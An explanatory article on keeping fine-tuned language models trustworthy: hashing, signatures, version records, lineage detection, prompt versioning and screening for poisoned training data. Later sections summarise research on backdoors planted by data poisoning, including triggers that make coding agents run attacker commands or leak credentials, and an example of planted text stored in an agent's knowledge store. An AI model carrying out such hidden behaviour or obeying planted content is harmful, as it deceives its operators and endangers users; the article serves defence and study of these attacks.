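# Data integrity of neural network outputs: detecting tampering and corruption, and restoring earlier versions

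## What it means for a model's outputs to have integrity

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts automatically until the program does well on a set of examples. A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its output can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a gap in the training examples. It can also be wrong because something in the system changed by accident or without permission. Data or a model has integrity if no such change has occurred since some recorded point.

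Some definitions of integrity are wider. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, defines it as allowing only authorised people to create or modify information, including training data, models and prompts. The chapter distinguishes integrity from confidentiality (who may read information) and availability (whether the system stays up). *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, defines integrity as both how far people can trust data given where it came from and whether anyone can verify that it has not changed unexpectedly on the way. Software can check for unexpected changes fairly well, but trust in the data's origin is much harder to automate.

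The usual protection is to save every version of the model, record how each was made, and restore an earlier one when the current one produces faulty outputs. But a copy saved after a fault entered the model contains that fault too. The central difficulty of the subject is determining how far snapshots and version control help against subtle faults of this kind.

An imaginary firm answers customers' questions with a language model of 8 billion weights, built on an open-weight base model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Every month the firm fine-tunes the model by training the latest version a little further on recent support conversations, then puts the result into service. After a year it has produced versions 1 to 12. Somebody plants bad examples in the training data for version 7, and nobody notices a problem until version 12. Because each version is built from the one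 before, versions 7 to 12 all carry the fault, and the firm's saved copies of them do too.

### From training data to the reader's screen

Training data comes first. For the base model it is a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and for each monthly update it is the firm's own conversations. A customer can influence those conversations simply by writing in. Data from outside can also change after somebody has approved it. As OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out, some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can swap what sits behind it. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a largely volunteer community that publishes security guidance.)

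Training uses the data to set the model's weights. Fine-tuning can change all 8 billion weights, or it can leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour. At two bytes per weight, the full model is a file of about 16 gigabytes, and an adapter is far smaller. Anyone who can write to the disk can alter either one. Altering the base model also changes how an unmodified adapter behaves.

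Next, serving software loads the weights into the memory of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. It also needs other files, including the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). OWASP warns that a change to any of these files can damage the model's behaviour or make it malicious. An intruder can also alter the weights in the running system, or the code that handles the model's input and output, without changing the stored files. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* treats this as a separate threat.

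The software sends the model the customer's question preceded by standing instructions, called the system prompt, and often adds documents from a database. In an example from OWASP, an attacker corrupts a system's answers without changing the model's weights. The attacker sends a support request containing an invented return policy, an automated agent stores a summary of it in a shared knowledge store, and later customers receive the policy as fact until someone finds and deletes the entry.

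The model uses the assembled prompt to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token according to its settings and appends it to the prompt, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The software then sends the finished text to the customer, possibly through several companies' machines.

OWASP's *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), a draft list of risks, gives that last stretch its own category, the output integrity attack, in which an attacker modifies what a model has produced. In OWASP's example, an attacker alters the output of a hospital's diagnostic model and patients get the wrong treatment. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* mentions two places where an attacker can do this, the interface that displays results and the connection between the model and that interface. OWASP's list has separate entries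 for manipulated training data and manipulated model parameters, so the output category is best kept for cases where the model worked correctly and its output changed afterwards.

OWASP's countermeasures include signatures on results, tamper-evident logs and encrypted connections. Many applications reach a model through a router, an intermediary that offers several providers' models at one address. Encrypted connections don't prevent the router from tampering with responses. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second connection to the provider. The router therefore has the whole exchange as plain text, and the application cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found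 malicious routers in use. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that the provider sign each response, which would let the recipient detect changes made in transit.

### Accident, tampering and poisoning

Some alterations are accidental. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on making training resilient, lists cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low-voltage operation among the things that can flip a bit, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Hardware catches many of these errors, but some cause silent data corruption, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines as a processor producing a wrong result without any sign of it. If that happens during training, the wrong numbers can end up in the weights.

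It is hard to say how often this matters. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes such events as relatively infrequent but says their effects can be substantial, and notes that Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek have all raised the problem. Its experiments inject simulated faults because researchers can rarely train on hardware known to be faulty. The results are therefore better evidence of what a fault can do than of how common faults are. People also cause accidents, and the NSA gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

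Tampering is deliberate, unauthorised alteration of the model, its surroundings or its outputs. It can target the live weights, the system prompt or the router.

Data poisoning happens earlier and needs no break-in. The attacker places examples in the training data, and the firm itself trains the model on them. Suppose the planted conversations in the imaginary firm's data all mention one spare-part number, and the answers all tell the customer to ring a fraudster's telephone line. Version 7 may then contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the part number. Poisoning the data is the common way to create a backdoor, though *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) also mentions attackers who control the training procedure or modify a finished model directly.

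*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes the two measures researchers usually use to score a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen result. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on all other inputs, which a good backdoor leaves almost unchanged. This is a problem for NSA's advice to treat slow decline as natural drift in the data and abrupt change as a probable attack. Version 7 need not show either on ordinary questions, so it could stay in service and pass on its fault for five months.

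### Three questions that get confused

When someone asks whether a model is "intact", they may mean any of these:

- Is this the object that somebody recorded?
- Was that object sound when they recorded it?
- Is the output true?

Suppose the firm takes version 7 out of storage in month 12 and finds that it matches the record bit for bit. The file has not changed since month 7, but the match can't reveal the backdoor, because training on the planted conversations created it before the firm saved the file. The match also can't reveal damage from a bit that flipped during training, because the firm saved the weights with that damage already in them, and restoring the file would bring it back.

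Whether a model is sound and whether its answers are true are separate questions. Version 6 was not poisoned, but if the firm changed its delivery charges in month 8, version 6 will quote the old ones. Version 7 is compromised, but it answers nearly all questions correctly if they don't mention the spare part.

So a yes to the question about the record doesn't answer the other two. Similarly, NSA's guidance says that content credentials, which are cryptographically protected notes on where a piece of media came from, give context but do not establish that the content is true. It also advises buyers to ask for certification that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. Because such a certificate covers only what is known, the firm could have signed one in good faith in month 7.

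### Hashes and signatures

Only the question about the record has a good mechanical answer. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a standard method, always produces a fingerprint of 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or 16 gigabytes. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in the usual computer encoding. Two different files could share a fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to produce two that do. If the firm records the hash of version 7 and gets the same value from the file five months later, it can assume the file hasn't changed.

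That works only if the recorded hash is safe. An intruder who can replace the model file may well be able to replace the hash stored next to it. A digital signature deals with this by tying the hash to a secret. A small example using RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how. The firm publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose the hash of a file is 4 (real hashes are far larger).

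1. To sign, the firm raises 4 to the power 7, which is 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
2. To check, anyone raises 16 to the power 3, which is 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. It equals the hash, so the signature is good.
3. If an intruder swaps in a file whose hash is 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch exposes the swap.

To sign the new file, the intruder would need the secret number 7, which is easy to find by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody can factor in practice. A large quantum computer could factor them, so NSA recommends quantum-resistant schemes. It also recommends that the original data be signed and that whoever makes a later revision sign it.

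A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key signed a particular hash. The firm's engineer would have signed version 7 like any other version. A model also consists of several files, any of which can matter, so signing a model properly takes more care than this example suggests.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A model's answer to an old question usually won't match the one on file character for character, even when nothing is wrong, so comparing the two is not a reliable way to check the model.

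A model can give different answers to the same request, partly by design. Serving software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it allows. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so the answer should repeat exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

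The cause is rounding. A language model does billions of additions, and because computers keep a limited number of digits, the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes changes in the order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines disagrees, and its argument is persuasive, because the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same GPU, gave identical results every time. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The wording of an answer can therefore depend on how many other people sent requests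 at the same time. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds other causes, including different implementations of the same operation and different GPU designs.

These tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model over the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the leading two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone twice changed nothing. Even a low rate can affect many answers, because an answer has many tokens and one changed token can change everything after it. In their test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes before they applied their remedy, and 38.1% still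 did afterwards.

Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model the size of the imaginary firm's, at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, its score on the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 1.92 percentage points across the 12 combinations. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation was 0.94 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, it fell to zero on AIME 2024 and 0.13 points on MATH500.

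A firm can remove much of this variation by using arithmetic that does not depend on the batch. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 of its Feynman answers were identical. In a separate test on an 8-billion-parameter model, the change increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42. A new GPU or software version could still change the results. A quick test can also miss the variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's scores did not vary with batch size on texts of 512 tokens, but at 384 tokens and a batch of 8, more than half of its steps showed some difference.

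Exact comparison still works for text that already exists. The firm can hash the answer its server sent and the answer the customer received, and if the hashes differ, the text changed on the way. But if the firm asks the same model last month's question again, different wording is very weak evidence of tampering or corruption.

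## Recording each version of a fine-tuned model

The same model can word its answers differently from one day to the next, so the firm has to identify each version by its files and settings. The 16-gigabyte file of weights only partly determines how the model behaves, so saving that file alone isn't enough. A snapshot is an unchangeable record of everything the firm needs to restore one version.

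| Item | What the firm loses without it |
|---|---|
| Base model identifier | The use of any adapter, and a way to tell whether a fault in a public base model affects the firm |
| Weights or adapter | The version itself, since retraining gives a similar model and not the same one |
| Tokenizer | Sensible output, because the weights expect a particular number for each token |
| Training data | The means to find out which versions learned from a bad record, or to retrain without it |
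| Training code | The chance to find a bug in how the firm filtered or formatted the data |
| Hyperparameters (training settings such as the step size) and seed (the starting point for random choices) | A close repeat of the training run |
| System prompt | The instructions that shaped every answer |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | A way to tell a changed model from a change in randomness |
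| Serving software version | An explanation for small differences after an upgrade |
| Evaluation results | A baseline for judging later versions |

Some of these items only work together. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out that an adapter needs the exact base model it was trained on, and that its behaviour on any other version is undefined. They find other hidden dependencies like this, such as a document search index that works only with the embedding model that turned its documents into lists of numbers. An operator can update that model and keep using the old index without seeing any obvious error.

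One proposal is a lockfile for AI systems. In ordinary programming, a lockfile lists the exact version of every package a program uses. For an AI system, it would also record which adapter goes with which base model, and which prompt goes with which model.

A model's name does not reliably identify it, because operators often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, and keep the old name even though the model computes slightly different numbers. The firm should record the hash of the file its server loads.

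A firm that rents a model over the internet can't save the model's weights. It can restore its own prompts and settings, but the provider decides which model they are used with. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4 was 84% accurate at recognising primes, and only 51% accurate three months later.

### Naming files by their contents

Snapshots need identifiers that nobody can quietly reuse for something else. Git, the version control system most programmers use, derives them from the files' contents. Git's manual describes it as a simple key-value store, in which a user puts in content and gets back a key for retrieving it. In an example from Stanford's *Secrets Revealed*, a user saves the word "sweet" in a file, and Git stores it under a name beginning aa823728, whatever the user called the file. Git computes that name by hashing the text together with a short header.

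This is content addressing, and it extends to a whole model in four steps:

1. The software hashes each file and stores it under its hash. If versions 7 and 8 use the same tokenizer, both hashes are the same and the store needs only one copy.
2. It writes a manifest, a short text file that lists every item in the snapshot with its hash.
3. It writes a version record containing the manifest's hash, the author, the date and the identifier of the previous version, called the parent.
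4. It hashes that record, and the result is the new version's identifier.

Git records each version as a commit. According to O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts*, each commit points to one complete snapshot, and most commits have a single parent. The programmer Ciro Santilli notes that Git includes the parent's identifier when it hashes a commit, so changing an old commit changes every commit that follows it.

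A toy version with small numbers shows why. Let a number stand for each version's contents, and compute the identifier by multiplying the parent's identifier by 3, adding the contents, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. Three versions with contents 20, 31 and 45 then get these identifiers:

- Version 1 has no parent, so its identifier is 20.
- Version 2 gets 3 × 20 + 31 = 91.
- Version 3 gets 3 × 91 + 45 = 318, which leaves a remainder of 27.

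If somebody changes the contents of version 1 from 20 to 21, the identifiers become 21, 94 and 36. Anyone who recorded 27 as the identifier for version 3 can tell that something in its history has changed, even without a copy of version 1.

### Tools for large files

Git handles 16-gigabyte files poorly because, by default, everyone who copies a project also copies its whole history. Git LFS (Large File Storage) avoids this by putting a small pointer file in Git and keeping the real file elsewhere, as KubeDojo's course page *Data Versioning with DVC* explains. The pointer contains the file's SHA-256 hash, so Git's chain of identifiers still covers the large file.

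DVC (Data Version Control) is an open-source tool that does the same for machine learning projects and also records how the files depend on each other. According to DVC's *Project Structure*, users normally version small metafiles with Git, while the data is stored in a separate cache. For a folder, DVC writes a file listing the hashes of everything inside, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify. This file is effectively a manifest. Each stage of a pipeline can list data, code and parameters as dependencies, and DVC treats the stage as out of date when any of them changes, according to DVC's *Glossary*.

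DVC has one weakness against deliberate tampering. DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* says that its hashes are usually MD5, an old method. A design note in Debian's source archive warns that people can manufacture two files with the same hash (a collision), especially with a weak method like MD5. An attacker could prepare a harmless dataset and a poisoned one that share an MD5 hash, get the harmless one approved and swap them later. Matching a file that the attacker did not prepare is far harder. MD5 is fine for catching accidents, but a firm worried about attackers should record SHA-256 hashes as well. Researchers also produced the first collision for SHA-1, Git's traditional hash, in 2017, and Git now checks for that kind of attack.

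Model registries sit on top of this storage and track which version is ready for use. Cesarano and Monperrus name two, the Hugging Face Hub and the MLflow Model Registry. The Hub, the main public site for open-weight models, keeps each model in a Git repository, so a user can request a particular commit. Requesting a model by name alone fetches whatever its owner published last. MLflow numbers a model's versions 1, 2, 3 and so on. It doesn't derive these numbers from the contents of the files, so the firm should also record the hashes.

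### How much to keep, and for how long

The 16 GB file of weights is enough to put a version back into service. Resuming an interrupted training run takes much more. Adam, the usual training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, which it uses to decide how far to move the weight at each step. A common set-up saves the following for every weight:

- the 16-bit number that the model computes with (2 bytes)
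- a more precise 32-bit copy that Adam updates (4 bytes)
- Adam's two averages (8 bytes)

That makes 14 bytes for each of the 8 billion weights, or 112 GB. The software can recreate the 16-bit number by rounding the 32-bit copy, so leaving it out reduces the total to 96 GB.

Adapters are far smaller. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a large matrix of weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has a 4096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4096 matrix, with 131,072 weights in total, or 1/128 as many. Adapting every large matrix in the layers of a model laid out like Llama-3.1-8B takes about 42 million weights, or 84 MB.

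| What the firm saves each month | One version | Twelve versions |
|---|---|---|
| Resumable checkpoint | 112 GB | 1,344 GB |
| Full weights | 16 GB | 192 GB |
| Adapter, with one shared copy of the base | 0.084 GB | about 17 GB |

Adapters also make it easy to recover the base model. In one experiment in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (Shapiro, 2026), adapter training on a small Qwen model trained 6.01 million added weights, compared with 180.6 million when half the model's layers were retrained. The hash of the base weights did not change during adapter training, so removing the added weights would restore the original model exactly.

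How many old versions should the firm keep? Many systems keep only the last few. If the firm kept four, then in month 12 it would have versions 9 to 12, and all of them contain the fault from version 7. To have one clean version left, it must keep at least two more versions than the number of updates between the fault's arrival and its discovery. Here that is 5 + 2 = 7, which covers versions 6 to 12. Nobody knows the delay in advance, and it is longest for exactly the faults that are hard to notice. Since a year of full weights takes only 192 GB, it makes sense to keep them all:

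- **Manifests, code, prompts and evaluation results:** permanently, since they take little space.
- **Weights or adapter of every version that went into service, and the base model:** as long as any descendant is in use.
- **Resumable checkpoints:** until the next version is in service. The firm can start a new round of fine-tuning from the plain weights.
- **Training data:** as long as the firm may lawfully keep it.

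The last item is awkward to keep because support conversations contain personal details, which a customer may have a right to have deleted. The firm can keep an identifier for each deleted conversation and still find out which versions were trained on it, but it can't inspect the text or retrain on it.

Failed experiments also need a rule. Shapiro marks as disposable any exploratory runs that retrain half the model, deletes their unsuccessful checkpoints after measurement, and does not allow any later model to descend from these runs. Otherwise, someone can use a leftover file in month 5 as the parent of version 6, with no record of how that file was made.

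### Tracing data through the versions

The parent links let the firm trace everything that went into version 9. Version 9's manifest lists only the ninth month's conversations, but following the links back through version 8, version 7 and so on leads to the other eight months of data and the base model.

When a bad record turns up, the firm has to search from the record to the versions trained on it. Suppose the firm finds one of the planted conversations. It looks up the conversation's identifier in the lists of training data, finds it in month 7, and then collects version 7 and all its descendants, which are versions 8 to 12. A search for manifests that list the conversation directly would return only version 7, and the firm might withdraw that version but leave version 12 in service. This search needs an identifier for each conversation, because a single hash of the month's file can show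 only whether the file has changed.

Tampering can also spread by a less obvious route, through training data. The conversations that the firm uses to train version 8 include answers that version 7 wrote. If the firm discarded its existing models and trained a new one from the base model on those conversations, the parent links would lead straight to the base model. But the fraudster's telephone number would still be in the data if any customer had mentioned the spare part. The record for each dataset should therefore name the model version that wrote its answers.

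Some models have several parents, so a search has to follow every branch. Cesarano and Monperrus give the examples of a merged model, which combines the weights of two or more others, and a distilled model, which learns to imitate another model's outputs. They also describe a case where no such record existed. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion images with captions, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could do that automatically, because no software connected the dataset to the models made from it.

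*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that current mechanisms often document isolated parts of a model's lifecycle but rarely connect them.

### Why retraining can't replace the record

An auditor can check some ordinary software by compiling the source code again and comparing hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for a trained model because the rounding differences that can change a model's answers also arise in training. There they grow over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure end with different weights. If the firm repeated version 7's training and got a different hash, it couldn't tell whether somebody had tampered with the original run or rounding had caused the difference.

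A small training job can produce the same model twice if the arithmetic is deterministic and the hardware and software are identical, so the claim that variation between runs is inherent to training is slightly too strong. But a firm can't count on having the same GPUs and drivers a year later.

The record made during training is the only authoritative account of where a version of a fine-tuned model came from. If nobody recorded which data a version was trained on, no later experiment will recover the full list. The training job should write the record automatically, because people forget details and sometimes have reasons to omit them.

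An attacker who controls the training machines can still produce a backdoored checkpoint with a false record that appears valid. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing how much the firm has to take on trust. Steps such as preparing the data, converting file formats and quantising the weights can give identical results every time, so an auditor can repeat them and compare hashes. Only the training step then goes unchecked.

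### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Records are often missing for models that people download, modify and publish under new names. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether weights alone can show that two models share an ancestor. The method relies on each block of a modern language model computing a correction and adding it to the block's input.

1. For each block, multiply the matrix that produces the correction by the matrix that reads the input. The result is a square matrix.
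2. Subtract the average of its diagonal from each diagonal entry. A matrix with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) has a diagonal average of 4, so it becomes (1, 1) and (2, −1).
3. Do the same for the other model, and measure how closely the remaining numbers line up. Identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.
4. Average the scores over all the blocks.

The subtraction is there because training pushes unrelated models towards a similar diagonal. On small GPT-2-type language models, subtracting cut the false similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

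On two small benchmarks, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Fine-tuned copies of 30-million-weight language models averaged 0.980, against 0.003 for independently trained ones. Thakur and Khoury also compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Two of its fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, while CodeLlama, which went through much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of the seven unrelated models scored above 0.0004. Shuffling a model's internal units to disguise it made no difference, but a direct attack on the signature in a small test network lowered the score to the detection threshold, with a 1.5% loss in performance.

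The method needs both sets of weights, and the two models must have the same depth and width. It also can't show which model came first. All twelve of the firm's versions would probably score high against each other, so the method could show that a stray file is one of the firm's, but not which month it came from. Distilled models scored 0.002, because they learn from another model's outputs and inherit none of its weights. A new model trained on version 7's answers would therefore look unrelated to version 7.

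Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use both weights and behaviour. They subtract the suspected child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to a common starting model to make a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. The parent, the child and the third model each answer the same 300 questions five times. A separate trained network then checks whether the answers of the child and the third model together account for the parent's.

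The method detected 97% of true relationships in a family of models descended from Llama-3.1-8B, with false alarms on 2% of unrelated pairs, and 99% in a Qwen2.5-1.5B family, with false alarms on 1%. In tests on image classifiers, parents scored higher than grandparents, so the score gives some idea of how closely two models are related. But training the comparison network requires known family relationships, and heavy pruning (deleting many of the weights) makes the method less effective. When Shang and colleagues distilled an image classifier into a different kind of network, detection fell from 99% to 76% for the best copy and 36% for the worst.

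Both methods could help settle a dispute over where a model came from, but they're a poor substitute for the firm's records because neither recovers the training data.

### Prompts need version control too

Changing a system prompt takes seconds and can affect every answer without altering the weights. In 2025, such changes went wrong three times at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X.

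In February, users noticed an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. Users could see the change because xAI let them view the prompt, and the company reversed it as soon as they pointed it out.

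In May 2025, Grok began giving answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Newsday reported that the company then promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

According to xAI, the July incident was an accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's statement that a software update reactivated a set of abandoned instructions. Grok posted antisemitic messages, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers had to experiment with the instructions to find the lines responsible.

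By then xAI was publishing its prompts, but it updated the published history by hand. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in that history. A few days later, however, Willison (2025) could link to a public commit that showed exactly which line xAI had added to correct a different fault.

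So the server should fetch the prompt from the version store by its identifier, rather than the firm copying the live prompt into the record afterwards. The server should refuse to run any prompt that nobody has approved. It should also log a hash of the full instructions it sends to the model, because the faulty lines in July came in through other code.

### If somebody can rewrite the history

Parent links don't stop someone with full control of the store from replacing the whole chain. In the toy example, an intruder changes version 1 and recomputes everything after it, giving 21, 94 and 36. The new chain passes every internal check. An insider at the firm could do the same to remove the planted conversations from version 7's record, and a later search would not flag versions 7 to 12.

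The firm can detect the change only if a copy of an old identifier is stored somewhere the intruder can't reach. One copy is enough to protect everything recorded before it, so the firm could send the newest identifier to its auditor each month. A signature on the manifest adds evidence of who approved the version.

That would reveal the damage but not restore the lost files. To keep the files recoverable, the firm needs write-once storage, which accepts new files but blocks overwriting and deletion until a set date. Some products let an administrator lift the lock early, so they protect against mistakes and ordinary intruders but not against a dishonest administrator. Customer conversations that the firm may have to delete should go in separate storage, with only their identifiers in the locked record.

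Permissions should be separate as well. The training job should be able to add versions but not delete them, the person who approves a release shouldn't be able to edit it, and the serving system should have read-only access. Different people should manage the storage and train the models, so that an insider would need a colleague's help to alter an old version and put it into service.

None of this prevents the original entry from being false. If the training job reports one dataset and uses another, write-once storage will preserve the wrong name. It will also preserve version 7 with its backdoor, so choosing a safe version to restore requires evidence from outside the store.

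## Screening training data for deliberate poisoning

Whether version 7 is safe to restore depends partly on its training data. The firm can screen the data for planted records before training, but this is much less reliable than comparing hashes.

### Why a poisoned dataset passes its hash check

The saved file of version 7 matches its hash despite the backdoor. The training data will also match its hash at every later check, because the fraudster's conversations were already among month 7's 20,000 when the firm hashed the data. Hashing each conversation on arrival wouldn't help either, because the text was already poisoned when the fraudster wrote it, so no clean original exists.

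Hashing catches changes made to data after the firm has hashed it, so the firm should hash the exact file its staff reviewed as soon as they finish. Suppose the staff review the file on Monday, an intruder adds conversations on Tuesday and training starts on Wednesday. If the firm hashed the file on Monday, the training job can compare hashes on Wednesday and stop, but a first hash taken on Wednesday would include the intruder's additions. The same check catches changes in a dataset made up of web addresses, as long as the firm hashed the content at those addresses as well as the list.

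According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, signatures and lineage records improve transparency, but they also do not establish by themselves that a model behaves safely.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to describe poison as a percentage of the training data. If an attack's success depended on that percentage, large models would be fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could supply.

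*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. These documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise.

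One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents contributed about 420,000, or 0.00016%. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably broken text, and the perplexity of the triggered outputs rose by more than 200.

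In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. A firm therefore can't expect to make poisoned examples less effective by adding clean ones.

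Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and the experiments did not show whether a backdoor planted this way would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether the effects of poisoning survive further training. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on text containing 0.1% poison, then put them through three stages of clean training to make agents that run commands on a computer. One kind of trigger was ordinary text that could turn up naturally on the victim's computer. For 92.7% of prompts containing it, the largest model still produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

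A second trigger, a rare string of characters, worked on only 10.5% of prompts. Hu and colleagues also tested this trigger with fewer poisoned documents. It worked on 20.0% of prompts in one training run with the full number of poisoned documents, and on 1.4% in a run with only 2,500. So clean training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but 250 poisoned documents are not always enough to create one.

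In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) again compared the effects of the number and percentage of poisoned examples, this time for a more complex behaviour. Their agent works normally until a chosen year, then also runs a hidden command that leaks the user's login credentials. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however large their share of the data, but commonly did from about 1,000 or more.

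Near that threshold, the result depended on chance. At one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training errors were almost identical, so the firm could not detect the problem from its training logs.

### Poisoned coding agents

A backdoor can do more damage in a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands, because the agent's outputs are actions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), an article by Microsoft's security researchers, covers the supply chain for post-training, which means all the training after a model's first large run. It discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

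*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured one attack of this kind, in which the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it for others to download. The paper is from the same month as the Microsoft article and shares three authors with it. The researchers used Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights and added poisoned coding sessions to about 2,400 clean ones.

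On tasks like those in the training data, the trigger worked at least 85.9% of the time with 600 or 1,200 poisoned sessions. It was less reliable on unfamiliar software projects, where average success ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% with 600 poisoned sessions and from 84.1% to 94.8% with 1,200. In a test of one harmful action with about 240 poisoned sessions or fewer, the attack never succeeded on unfamiliar projects. The amount of clean data stayed the same, so the number and percentage of poisoned sessions rose together, and these results can't separate their effects.

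| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Too little poison | Enough poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | A hidden command that leaks credentials | Fewer than 750 examples | Usually 1,000 or more |
| Syros and colleagues, fine-tuning | A harmful command in an unfamiliar project | About 240 sessions | About 600 for partial success, 1,200 for 84% to 95% |

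"Near-constant" in the title of the 2025 paper means that the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes with the amount of clean data. The number does depend on which behaviour the attacker wants the model to learn. For the imaginary firm, which trains on 20,000 conversations a month, a behaviour that needs 1,000 examples would take 5% of one month's data. An attacker could generate these conversations by having software write to the support desk.

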